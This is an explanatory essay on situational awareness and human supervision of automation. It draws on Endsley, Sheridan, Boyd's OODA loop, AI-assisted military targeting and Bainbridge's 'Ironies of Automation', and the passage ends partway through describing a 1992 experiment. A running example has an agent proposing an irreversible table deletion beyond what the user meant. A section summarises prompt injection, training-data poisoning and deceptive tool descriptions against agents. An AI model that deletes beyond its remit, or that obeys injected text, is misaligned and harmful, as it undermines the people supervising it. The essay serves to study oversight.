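# Situational awareness and human supervision of automated decision systems

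## What a person supervising an automated system needs to know

Situational awareness is a person's knowledge of the relevant facts around them, what those facts mean for the task, and what will probably happen next. Military pilots were already using the phrase when researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, took it up in the 1980s, usually as "situation awareness". They have since studied it in control towers, hospitals, power plants and cars. Much of their interest comes from automation. Someone who hands a task to a machine is often still responsible for stepping in when the machine goes wrong, and has to do so without the knowledge that comes from doing the work.

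A recent example is the software agent, an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files, towards a goal someone has set. Suppose a developer at an online shop tells an agent to free up storage in the company's database. Half an hour later, the agent asks the developer to approve or refuse the deletion of a table named "orders_archive". The screen shows the command, the size of the table and a short note that the table has had no writes for fourteen months and appears unused.

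Very little of the information she needs to judge the request is on the screen. She needs to know whether this is the live database or a test copy, what the table holds, and which programs read it, including those that belong to colleagues she seldom talks to. She also needs to know whether a backup exists, how long the company keeps it, and whether anyone has ever managed to restore one. She needs to consider whether her own instruction to "free up storage" covered business records or only temporary files. It would also help to know what the agent will do if she refuses, since it may propose another table.

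### Perception, comprehension, projection

Most of the field follows the account of Mica Endsley, an engineer who defined situation awareness in the late 1980s. She restated the definition in a chapter of Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, a volume of conference papers from 1994. The definition has three levels. Level 1 is "the perception of the elements in the environment" within some span of time and space. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", which Endsley says always depends on the person's goals. Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

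The developer has much of the first level, perception. She has read the command, the table's name and the fact that nobody has written to the table for fourteen months, and all of this information is correct. But suppose the finance department's tax export reads the table once a year. A table that nobody writes to may be abandoned, or it may be a finished archive that people consult but never change. If she takes the fourteen months without writes as a sign of disuse, she has misunderstood what they mean.

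Projection can fail even when the supervisor understands the current situation. A colleague who knows about the tax export might approve anyway because there is a backup, without working out that the company keeps backups for only thirty days and the export next runs in three months. By the time anyone misses the table, no copy will be left.

In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley describes an accident with the same gap. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia, accepted a late change of runway. They meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo and entered "R", its label on their chart, into the flight management computer. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They turned back towards the correct course while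 still descending, and hit a mountain. Endsley notes that they were aware of their altitude but gave no indication of knowing how close the ground was.

### Supervisory control

The developer's job resembles what Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been calling supervisory control since the 1970s. In supervisory control, a person plans a task and instructs, monitors and corrects the machine that carries it out. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior. Report of a Workshop*, defined it as "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes in systems that are otherwise automatically controlled".

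Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew supervisory control as two loops. In the outer loop, the person instructs a computer and receives reports from it. In the inner loop, the computer acts on the process and measures the results without the person. So the supervisor mostly sees what the computer passes on. Unless she looks at the table herself, the developer knows about it largely through the agent's note.

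Sheridan divides a supervisor's work into five stages. In planning, the developer decides what she wants and what is off limits. In teaching, she turns that into instructions. She then monitors the agent while it works and intervenes if it strays, either by giving new instructions, which returns her to teaching, or by taking over. Once the job is done, she learns from it and applies the lesson to the next plan, for example that a lack of writes does not prove something is unused. Sheridan's 1984 list also has a separate entry for discovering that the machine has failed or finished, and a later version from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) includes diagnosing problems. Both additions seem right, since a supervisor can watch attentively and still not recognise a failure.

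The deletion request arrives in the middle of this cycle, but the developer needs information from the planning stage to decide whether to approve it. If she had listed the business records then, she would recognise the table's name.

Agents have changed the stages somewhat. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and asked them to draw their own workflows. Planning now included the first round of teaching, because a plan in ordinary language also serves as the instruction. Reviewing finished work and waiting had become separate stages. Participants firmly distinguished waiting from monitoring, and one of them spent the time on other work or on YouTube. The researchers then studied developers' discussions on Reddit. In a first sample of 30 threads, they marked 366 passages about review and 73 about monitoring.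 Forum posts are a poor measure of how people spend their time, and the researchers had picked threads with a lot of discussion of supervision. Still, the imbalance suggests that these supervisors learn a good part of what they know about the agent's work after the agent has done it.

### How much the machine does

In *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015) treat automation as a continuum. They credit Sheridan and a colleague with the first scale for it, which has ten levels from fully manual to fully automatic. The degree of automation is how much of the information gathering, analysis, decision-making and action a machine does in place of a person.

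Endsley's ten-level scale classifies automation by whether the person, the computer or both fill each of four roles: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. An agent that must ask before it acts sits near level seven, where the computer generates the option and carries it out, the person selects, and both monitor. If the developer ticks a box marked "always allow", the computer takes over selection and the system moves to level nine, one short of full automation, though what she can see on her screen may hardly change.

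People often describe the same difference as being "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can step in. Barshi, writing about aviation, thinks the field still struggles to move people from on the loop to in the loop in time to matter, and borrows a description of some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong". The silence is a problem because the supervisor gets no cue that it is time to act.

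Without a cue, a supervisor has to rely on her mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves, to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do. Sheridan thought such a model valuable because she can use it to test an action in her head before trying it for real. This matters little when an action is easy to try again, but more when it may be irreversible, such as deleting a database table.

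A mental model can also be precise but wrong, and Sheridan measured precision and correctness separately. He used "knowledge" to mean how far a person has narrowed down the possibilities. Suppose a supervisor asks whether any program still reads the table and whether a backup will outlast the next reading. These two yes-or-no questions allow four possible states. At first she has no idea and treats all four as equally likely. If she then becomes certain of one, she gains log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits of knowledge, even if she picked the wrong state.

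Calibration is the match between a supervisor's beliefs and the truth. One of Sheridan's measures of it is relative entropy, the sum over all states of q × log(q/p), where p is the probability she gives a state and q is its true probability. When one state has a true probability of 1, this reduces to log(1/p) for that state. The result is zero if she was sure of that state, two bits if she thought it was one of four equally likely states, and infinity if she had ruled it out. Sheridan thought the infinity made sense. No evidence can convince a person of a possibility she gives zero probability, at least if she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability.

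### Losing track

People who have only been watching an automated system respond more slowly and perform worse when they must take over from it. Psychologists have reproduced this effect, called the out-of-the-loop problem, in the laboratory. Endsley traces it partly to fading skills and partly to lost awareness, since watching is more passive than doing and automation often changes the feedback that the task used to provide. Taylor and Selcon warned that an operator outside the loop may find it "difficult, if not impossible" to follow what is going on.

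Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its real error rate warrants, usually after it has worked reliably for a long time. A developer who has approved two hundred harmless requests from an agent and approves the next one without reading it may well be complacent, though the term is stricter here than in everyday use. If errors are rare and easy to undo, a glance is about the right amount of checking. But the two hundred requests may have been to read files, in which case she can't infer from them how often the agent makes mistakes when deleting files.

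Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice, or missing a problem it fails to flag, despite available evidence that the machine is wrong. The developer would have shown automation bias if the finance department's schedule had been open in another window, with the table's name on it, and they had approved because the agent had described the table as unused in its note.

### Measuring awareness

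Nobody can observe awareness directly, so researchers have built many instruments to measure it. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, counted 38 in a review of 14 earlier reviews and judged that the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) had the most extensive evidence of validity.

In SAGAT, Endsley's method for measuring situational awareness, the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks questions about all three levels of awareness. A fighter pilot might have to give another aircraft's altitude, say whether it is a threat and predict where it is heading. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's records or with the judgement of experts who know the full situation.

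When a simulation is frozen to question people, they may forget things during the questioning, and the interruption may change how they behave. Endsley tested the first concern with twelve former military pilots in fifteen simulated air battles. On the ten questions she could score against the simulator's data, errors did not increase with delay, even five or six minutes after the freeze. In a second experiment, stopping the simulation did not disturb normal behaviour. The memory test was a favourable case, because experts were recalling things that mattered to them. Moens and colleagues found that reviews still disagree about how intrusive the freezes are.

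They also report that SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. Endsley, who invented SAGAT, is also one of its main assessors, as her company, SA Technologies, lists a meta-analysis of the method among her publications. The percentages also don't show how large the differences were.

The need for a simulation limits how situation awareness can be measured in practice. In *physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity during computer tasks to look for a measure that would not interrupt people. Measuring awareness may be easier with software agents than with aircraft, because an approval request already stops the work. An experimenter could hide the screen at that point and ask what the command will affect.

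Taylor developed the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) from interviews in which RAF aircrew described examples of good and poor awareness. People rate the demands on their attention (D), the attention they had to supply (S) and their understanding (U), and the score is U − (D − S). Suppose a pilot rates understanding at 6, demand at 3 and supply at 5. The score is 8. If only the demand rating changes, rising to 6, the score falls to 5 even though the pilot reports the same understanding. Taylor and Selcon offered the formula as an initial working hypothesis and said they did not know whether a single number made sense.

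A more direct approach is to let something go wrong and see what the person does. Endsley has timed how long people take to recover after automation fails. Such results are objective and clearly matter, but they depend on more than awareness. A pilot may respond badly because they lack information, or they may understand everything and still choose badly or press the wrong switch. A developer who refuses a planted harmful deletion may have understood it, or may refuse every deletion. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance, so people with good awareness can still perform badly, and the reverse. Researchers also dispute whether situation awareness explains accidents at all.

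Self-ratings of situational awareness often don't match objective scores. Moens and colleagues found that most studies comparing SART with question-based tests reported no significant correlation, though some found a moderate one. This is partly because people rate their awareness based on their own understanding of the situation, which may be wrong. They can tell when they are lost, but they don't notice when they are missing a fact. Workload also affects SART ratings through the formula used to calculate them, and the outcome of a task can influence how people rate their awareness afterwards. Endsley cites a missile trial in which pilots' later ratings of their own awareness closely tracked how well they had performed.

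Endsley suspected that self-ratings mostly reflect confidence. That would make them closer to knowledge than to calibration, in Sheridan's terms, and the developer who is sure that nobody reads the table would rate herself highly. One study in the review by Moens and colleagues allows a direct check, because its test measured both how accurate people's answers were and how confident they were in them. SART self-ratings rose with confidence and fell with accuracy.

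## Boyd's observe, orient, decide, act loop and the problem of speed

Endsley's three levels describe what a supervisor knows, but they don't limit how long she may take to learn it. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, made time central to his model. He saw a fight as a contest between people who each repeatedly observe, orient themselves, decide and act, a cycle he called the OODA loop. In the popular version, the advice is to go through the loop faster than the opponent. This advice is hard to apply when supervising a machine, because the machine usually completes the loop faster than the supervisor.

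### From dogfights to a theory of conflict

Boyd spent six years teaching and studying tactics at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* for publication in 2018, writes that Boyd never lost his standing $40 bet with all comers. The bet was that he could start with an opponent on his tail and outmanoeuvre them for a kill in under 40 seconds.

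After retiring in 1975, Boyd took a small contract from NASA to explain why piloted simulations and mock air combat gave different results. Chet Richards, who worked with Boyd and later drew his diagram for him, traces a briefing of August 1976 to that contract in *John Boyd, Conceptual Spiral, and the meaning of life* (2013). Until the late 1960s, fighter designers concentrated on gaining energy, meaning height and speed. Boyd thought a fighter also had to lose energy quickly, and to switch between the two faster than its opponent. He called such a switch a fast transient. For example, a pilot with an attacker close behind could slow down into a sudden hard turn, making the attacker overshoot.

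*Fast transients?* (Slightly East of New, 2010) recounts how Boyd moved from aircraft to people on the next chart, where he claimed that a side working at a faster tempo will seem ambiguous to its opponents and "generate confusion and disorder". In "Patterns of Conflict", a briefing he revised from 1977 to 1986, he tested the idea on military history from Sun Tzu to the blitzkrieg and advised getting inside the adversary's loop. He argued that the slower side forms a picture of what is happening, but events have moved on by the time it acts, so its picture never matches what it faces.

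His best-known example was the Korean War, in which he had flown F-86 Sabres. The Air Force believed that Sabres had shot down ten MiG-15s for every Sabre lost, although the MiG climbed and accelerated better. Boyd argued that Sabres won because their bubble canopy let a pilot see more and their hydraulic controls let him change manoeuvre sooner, so he completed each loop faster.

Historians have since lowered the ratio considerably. In *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Robinson withdraws the ten-to-one figure he had used in an earlier book and collects estimates ranging from about eight to one down to nearly even. Many MiGs were lost without a duel. In two Soviet divisions, almost half the losses between January and August 1952 came during take-off or landing. One estimate is that the Sabres destroyed 1.4 MiGs for each Sabre lost against two elite Soviet divisions, and about nine against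 everyone else. The canopy and the controls were the same in both cases, so most of the difference probably came from the pilots' training and experience. Boyd himself told one critic that the loop had come from flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17 prototypes. The correction removes the loop's most famous evidence but does not show that the idea is wrong.

Boyd used the phrase "OODA loop" for nearly twenty years without defining it on paper. In *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), published on his website, Richards counts 319 earlier slides. The phrase appears by itself on only five of them, never with a definition. Richards received a pencil sketch of the loop by post in early 1995. He and Boyd argued over the arrows, and by January 1996 Boyd had finished a four-slide briefing around the sketch. Boyd's defenders often complain, correctly, that critics attack a simple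 circle he never drew. But the popular version is partly his own, since he was still describing the loop as a plain sequence of steps in 1989, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*.

### The stages and the shortcut

The complete diagram is in Air University's *Errata* to the 2018 book. Observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and the results of one's own actions. It feeds orientation, which feeds decision, which feeds action. Boyd labelled decision "hypothesis" and action "test", because people who act also find out whether they had understood the situation. Feedback returns to observation, and a person can start one stage before finishing the previous one.

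Orientation is the interpretation of what a person observes. Boyd drew it as five connected parts: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and analysis and synthesis (taking ideas apart and recombining them). In his May 1987 briefing *Organic Design for Command and Control*, Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes the other three.

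A developer is reviewing her agent's proposal to delete the "orders_archive" table. She may have worked at companies that left dead tables everywhere, and her present team may admire people who tidy up. The agent's note is the new information. To analyze it, she would need to distinguish "nobody writes to it" from "nobody reads it".

Two arrows in Boyd's diagram, both labelled "implicit guidance and control", leave orientation and skip the decision stage. One goes to action, as when a practised pilot turns before he has consciously chosen to. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, thinks most actions in a fight should take this route, since deciding deliberately every time is slow and easy to disrupt. The other arrow goes back to observation, because orientation also affects where a person looks. For example, a developer who already believes the table is no longer used has no reason to open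 the finance department's schedule.

Letting orientation guide action without a deliberate decision saves time a pilot needs in a dogfight, but it is less desirable in supervision. Someone who approves the two-hundredth harmless request by reflex takes the same shortcut. When an agent asks permission to do something irreversible, the purpose of asking a person is to get a deliberate decision.

Boyd wanted implicit guidance between people as well as within one person. He thought a group could manage with few explicit orders if its members had faced the same varied situations together and come to understand them in similar ways. A colleague of ten years who is told to "free up storage" knows not to delete business records. An agent may infer this too, but the developer can't rely on shared experience to ensure that it does, so she has to spell out more than she would to the colleague.

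Observation corresponds roughly to perception in Endsley's levels of situational awareness. Orientation covers both comprehension and projection, since Richards describes it as the mental models we use to predict the effects of our actions. Decision and action fall outside situational awareness.

Endsley and Boyd also differ on what understanding is. Endsley defines it as a state of knowledge, which an experimenter can sample by freezing a simulation. Boyd saw orientation as a process as well as a state, and Greenwood and Hoffman, in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, quote him as saying "You're always orienting". A good score when the simulation freezes doesn't show how quickly the person would have changed their mind a minute later. A supervisor of a fast machine needs both an accurate understanding of the situation and the ability to revise it quickly.

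### When the machine is faster

Suppose a machine starts to go wrong, and its supervisor needs T seconds to understand the problem and decide what to do. If the machine acts every t seconds, it performs about T/t actions before any correction. With illustrative values of T = 70 and t = 5, it performs 14.

Whether that matters depends on how many of them she can undo. If each action independently has probability p of being irreversible, the chance that at least one of n actions is irreversible is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. One estimate of p for real software agents is 0.8%, which gives a chance of 1 − 0.992¹⁴, or about 11%, that at least one of the fourteen actions is irreversible.

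An agent twice as fast completes 28 actions before the supervisor can correct it, and the chance that at least one is irreversible rises to about 20%. If the supervisor has to correct an agent running at the original speed ten times in a day, the agent completes 140 actions in total before the corrections arrive, and the chance is about 68%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because irreversible actions probably cluster. During a clean-up in which one action in ten deletes something for good, fourteen actions have a 77% chance of including at least one permanent deletion. But many irreversible actions are harmless, such as sending a correct email, so these percentages overstate the chance of damage in ordinary work. T also starts only when the supervisor has a reason to look, so if she notices nothing for an hour, her 70 seconds add little to the total delay.

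A supervisor can stop an agent before working out how to correct it. If she can halt it within ten seconds, only two actions pass, with a 1.6% chance that one is irreversible, and she can then take as long as she likes to understand what happened. This works for most software, but it works badly for a car at speed or for air defence, where the Patriot missile crews of 2003 had very little time and waiting was itself dangerous.

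Requiring approval before every action removes the gap, since the machine waits, but the difference in speed then creates a queue. If the agent could produce an action every 5 seconds and a proper review takes 70 seconds, one reviewer can keep up with a fourteenth of the agent's potential output. The reviewer's employer can accept the slower pace, pay for more reviewers, or let the reviews get shorter, which adds no immediate expense.

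Boyd advised commanders to compress their own time and stretch out the enemy's, so that the enemy always responded to a situation that had already passed. A supervisor watching a fast agent can also end up responding to situations that have already passed, even though nobody is trying to confuse her.

### The military case for speed

Armed forces still have reasons to want the faster machine. Daniels (2021) sets out the argument in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* before criticising it. According to this argument, teams of people and machines will act sooner than their opponents, and a consistent lead in acting and reacting could decide a war. Rival powers can get similar technology, so a state that holds back may be the slower side. The historian Martin van Creveld, whom Robinson quotes, compared the slower side to a chess player who gets one move for every two of the opponent's. To people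 who hold this view, a human check that takes 70 seconds gives the opponent time to act several times.

They expect machines to speed up understanding as well as action. Software can combine far more reports than a staff officer can read, which would shorten T. Advocates of military AI also promise greater accuracy and fewer casualties, according to The Conversation. The argument is strongest for defense against an incoming missile, where a correct answer is useless if it comes too late.

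One objection is that a model of two pilots may not fit anything larger. The British officer Jim Storr, whom Richards quotes, pointed out that an army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and apparently 24 to carry it out. Its loop would last at least 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted much faster. Storr concluded that "there is no OODA loop" because people observe and orient all the time and decide only now and then.

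Richards replies that this refutes the circular version of the loop but not Boyd's final diagram, which has no fixed sequence. That seems fair, but it weakens the advice to go round faster, because without a cycle there is no cycle time to compare. Greenwood and Hoffman, who admire Boyd, emphasize relative tempo instead, and for strategy they replace his stages with a slower process in which groups spend much of their effort on finding the right problem. Cavanaugh (2021), in *The Weakness of OODA*, thinks faith in the loop leads people to aim for speed and overlook their other options. Slowing down can be one of these. Richards cites research on carmakers which found that a company can finish a design sooner by delaying decisions until it won't have to revisit them.

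*Initial Thoughts On Boyd* (2019) lists conditions under which the model applies. Actions should take roughly as long as orientation or less, have strong immediate effects, use few resources and be quick to reverse. A turn in a dogfight fits well, because a pilot who turns the wrong way can often turn back. A missile strike has a strong immediate effect, but it fits less well because nobody can reverse it.

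The second objection is that speed does not correct bad orientation. Daniels notes that acting fast on compromised information makes the consequences worse, and that a quick decision may come at the wrong moment. He cites a 2020 RAND Corporation war game in which decisions at machine speed led to faster escalation and machines responded poorly to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate.

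In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) goes further and argues that machine learning cannot supply the understanding that orientation requires. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote, and his claim about what machines can never do looks less secure. The objection holds without that claim, because a highly capable system that works from a wrong definition of its target will find the wrong targets efficiently.

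### Machine-generated target lists

Both objections can be tested against the target lists that armies now draw up with software. On 3 April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. According to a summary of the claims in Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they matched, and at one point its list held as many as 37,000 people. Officers reportedly knew that it was only 90% accurate. One source said they spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, and used the time to make sure the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

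At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly five weeks for a team of thirty. A serious examination of the raw intelligence might take much longer. Still, an army could review a list of this length more slowly, so a short review seems to be partly a choice about how quickly to strike.

The content of the check matters more than its length. If one name in ten was wrong, the system would have misidentified about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. Checking the target's sex would remove the women among them but none of the male civilians, however carefully the officer looked. In Endsley's terms, the officer perceived one fact correctly but learned almost nothing about what it meant.

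The Israeli army disputes this account. It told the *Guardian* that it directs its strikes only at military targets. The Conversation reports that the army also says analysts must carry out "independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. According to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, the army says such tools only help to manage intelligence. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the army rejects "outright" the charge of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people.

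The 20-second figure remains an allegation, though a plausible one. Abraham relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, and Fortune could not verify what they said. The *Guardian* also published their accounts, but it had received them from Abraham (The Washington Times, 2024), so its report is not independent confirmation. The army's statement about examinations describes what analysts must do, but officers could have hurried despite that rule. RUSI suggests automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue as possible reasons.

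If the officers' account is right, both objections apply. Boyd's pilot needed speed because his opponent was responding to every move. The officers said most people on the list were of low importance, and few can have been reacting within seconds to the analyst reviewing their names. Waiting an hour for a better check would often have had little downside. The system's criteria for identifying militants also determined who appeared on the list, so working through it faster would only have repeated the same mistakes sooner.

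Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe a similar effect in military intelligence work, where machine-selected options can narrow what people consider before any review begins. They regret the loss of friction, the delays and difficulties that used to force commanders to pause, whereas Boyd wanted to minimize his own side's friction. Annett and Giordano have the better case for decisions to kill. They propose compulsory human checkpoints when a decision crosses a set threshold of escalation, along with records that others can audit.

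The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war they began against Iran in early 2026, with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that uses AI. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after a month at 13,000. The first day's figure averages one target every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long people reviewed each target, since many teams work in parallel and planners may have chosen targets long before. But former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports the same worry from a hearing in Washington in September.

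Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war with many causes can't settle whether speed brings victory, but in this one, great tactical speed clearly did not bring the expected strategic result.

The evidence on civilian harm is harder to interpret. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. This is an outsider's opinion about a type of risk and doesn't establish that software chose the school. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines early American use of AI in Somalia and reports that civilian harm increased when the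 military introduced it. Other changes in the campaign could explain the increase, but Shabibi found no evidence of the reduction that advocates had promised.

### Agents that can't trust what they read

A fighter pilot could usually trust what he saw, and an enemy who wanted to jam his radar had to overcome physical constraints. Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, argue that software agents have no such protection. An agent also runs a loop, in which it reads files and web pages, interprets them, chooses a step and carries it out with a tool. Some of what it reads may come from an attacker, who can get inside the agent's loop by writing a paragraph on a web page, without the speed Boyd relied on to get inside an adversary's loop.

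The best-known method is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read and the agent follows them. Raghavan and Schneier trace the weakness to the design of language models, which process trusted instructions and untrusted text in the same way, with nothing that reliably marks which has authority. They find weaknesses at the other stages too. An attacker can distort the model's orientation by poisoning training data months in advance, or corrupt its decisions by tampering with later training. At the action stage, a tool misleadingly described as running a query may copy out a database.

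Speed makes this worse because it leaves less time for verification. Raghavan and Schneier describe the tradeoff as "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." An agent that is fast and smart can't check its inputs, one that is smart and secure has to check everything slowly, and one that is fast and secure must be limited in what it can do.

They argue from how the systems work and don't measure how often attacks succeed, and parts of their argument are too strong. They hold that AI can't do the checking because the checker would share the same weakness. When Schneier reposted the essay on Schneier on Security, a reader objected that people often build systems more reliable than their parts. A second model that sees different information might catch some attacks, and an agent without permission to delete anything can't delete a table, whatever it reads. But they are right on the central point that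 an agent can interpret its material correctly, report it honestly and still be wrong, because someone else wrote the material.

Suppose the agent called "orders_archive" unused because it had found a comment in an old file saying the table was obsolete. An attacker may have planted the comment, or a colleague may have written it before the finance department built its export. The agent's note to the developer would be the same in either case, and a more careful summary would not help her.

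She can't inspect the model's training or reread everything the agent has seen, but she can ask where the decisive claim came from and who could write there. She can also compare the deletion with her own instruction and check what the command will do instead of relying on its description. Most usefully, she can look for evidence that didn't pass through the agent, such as the database's record of which programs have read the table. She should stop the agent before she starts checking, because the checks take time. If they raise T from 70 seconds to three minutes while the agent carries on with other work, it takes 36 actions instead of 14, and the chance that at least one is irreversible rises from 11% to about 25%.

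Boyd distrusted the habit of answering every failure of command with more sensors, computers and displays. In "Organic Design" he quoted van Creveld's account of Yeshayahu Gavish, an Israeli general in the war of June 1967. Gavish received the usual reports, but he also visited units, sent his own staff members to follow two of the divisions, and listened to his subordinates' radio traffic. He once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a subordinate's headquarters. The reports from that headquarters would presumably have repeated the mistake.

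## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

Gavish could recognise a false report because he had been following the battle in other ways. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why operators of automated industrial plants often lack such independent knowledge, and much of the laboratory research since then tests parts of its argument.

### What automation leaves for people to do

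Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which tends to be the rare and difficult cases. Nobody planned these leftover tasks as a job, so the operators may get little help with them. They also have to deal with the designer's own mistakes.

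When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so the operator needs more skill than average but has had less practice. Manual skills fade without use, and people struggle to recall knowledge they seldom need. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice because much of this knowledge develops only when people use it and see the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

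An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observed that people who control a plant by hand remember the predictions and decisions they have made from the instrument readings, rather than the readings themselves, and that these take time to build up. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over has no time to prepare in this way.

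The developer with the "orders_archive" table is in a similar position. If she had cleaned up the database herself, she would have spent the half hour looking through tables, ruling some out and forming guesses about others. The agent did that work, so she receives its request without having drawn those conclusions.

Bainbridge argued that people are bad at monitoring automation as well as at taking over from it. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

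A more serious difficulty is that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. If the computer works faster and considers more factors, the operator can't follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her argument is strongest where the computer has all the relevant information. If the developer knows about the tax export and the agent does not, she may catch its mistake even if she reasons more slowly.

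Some of Bainbridge's remedies make sudden takeovers rarer. A process that can be stopped at low cost should shut itself down. One that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For slower failures, operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. But simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so the training has to teach general strategies. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most investment in training.

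She also wanted automation to fail obviously. A controller that corrects for a developing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot corrected for a failing engine. The pilot didn't notice until the autopilot could no longer compensate and the aircraft plunged thousands of feet.

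Bainbridge's paper reports no new experiment, and the studies she cites had conflicting results. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but that an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator. Researchers were still debating this difference between simple and complex work nearly forty years later.

### After an expert system fails

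Endsley divides the out-of-the-loop problem into two parts, detecting that the automation has failed and working out what state the system is in. In 1995 she and a colleague studied the second part by having people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem.

The experiment compared five ways of dividing control between people and an expert system. Either the person decided without help, the system made recommendations, the system acted on its choice if the person agreed, the system acted unless the person objected, or the system decided alone. Then the expert system failed and people had to decide by themselves.

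People who had been working under full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had been deciding by hand, and their situational awareness was lower. Those who had kept some control over the decisions lost less awareness. The loss was mainly in comprehension. People under full automation perceived the basic facts about as well as the others did but understood less of what the facts meant for the task.

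This pattern suggests that people had not just stopped paying attention, because then they should have missed facts as well. Endsley and her colleague thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. Someone who has to choose a route must compare the options with the goal before the task can continue, while someone who is watching can read every value on the same display without making that comparison. Kaber and Endsley describe the passive role as observing another controller's actions and agreeing or disagreeing with them. A person can agree after asking only whether a proposal looks reasonable.

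Research on memory supports this explanation. People remember information better when they have to think about its meaning, and they remember answers they produced themselves better than answers they read. Bainbridge saw that this is awkward for designers, because operators may learn less about the plant from a display so clear that they take it in without thinking.

A supervisor could protect her understanding by making every decision herself and comparing her answer with the machine's. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which the system performed worse with the computer's help than without it, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

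In the 1995 experiment, performance suffered through slower decisions, which matter more to a pilot than to a developer whose agent is waiting for an answer. Poorer comprehension is more dangerous for the developer than delay, because she may answer promptly and get it wrong.

### Missing the machine's mistakes

A supervisor has to notice a failure before she can start to understand it. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested whether 24 adults would notice such failures in a simple flight simulation. Participants had to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel in several tanks and supervise a computer that monitored four gauges, all at once. In every ten-minute period, 16 faults made a pointer drift from its normal position. The computer usually detected and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed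 on, and the participant had about ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

For half of the participants, the computer's reliability was the same in every period, with the computer catching 14 of the 16 faults for some and nine for others. For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. All the participants completed 12 periods over four sessions, and the experimenters switched off the computer's fault detection for the last two periods.

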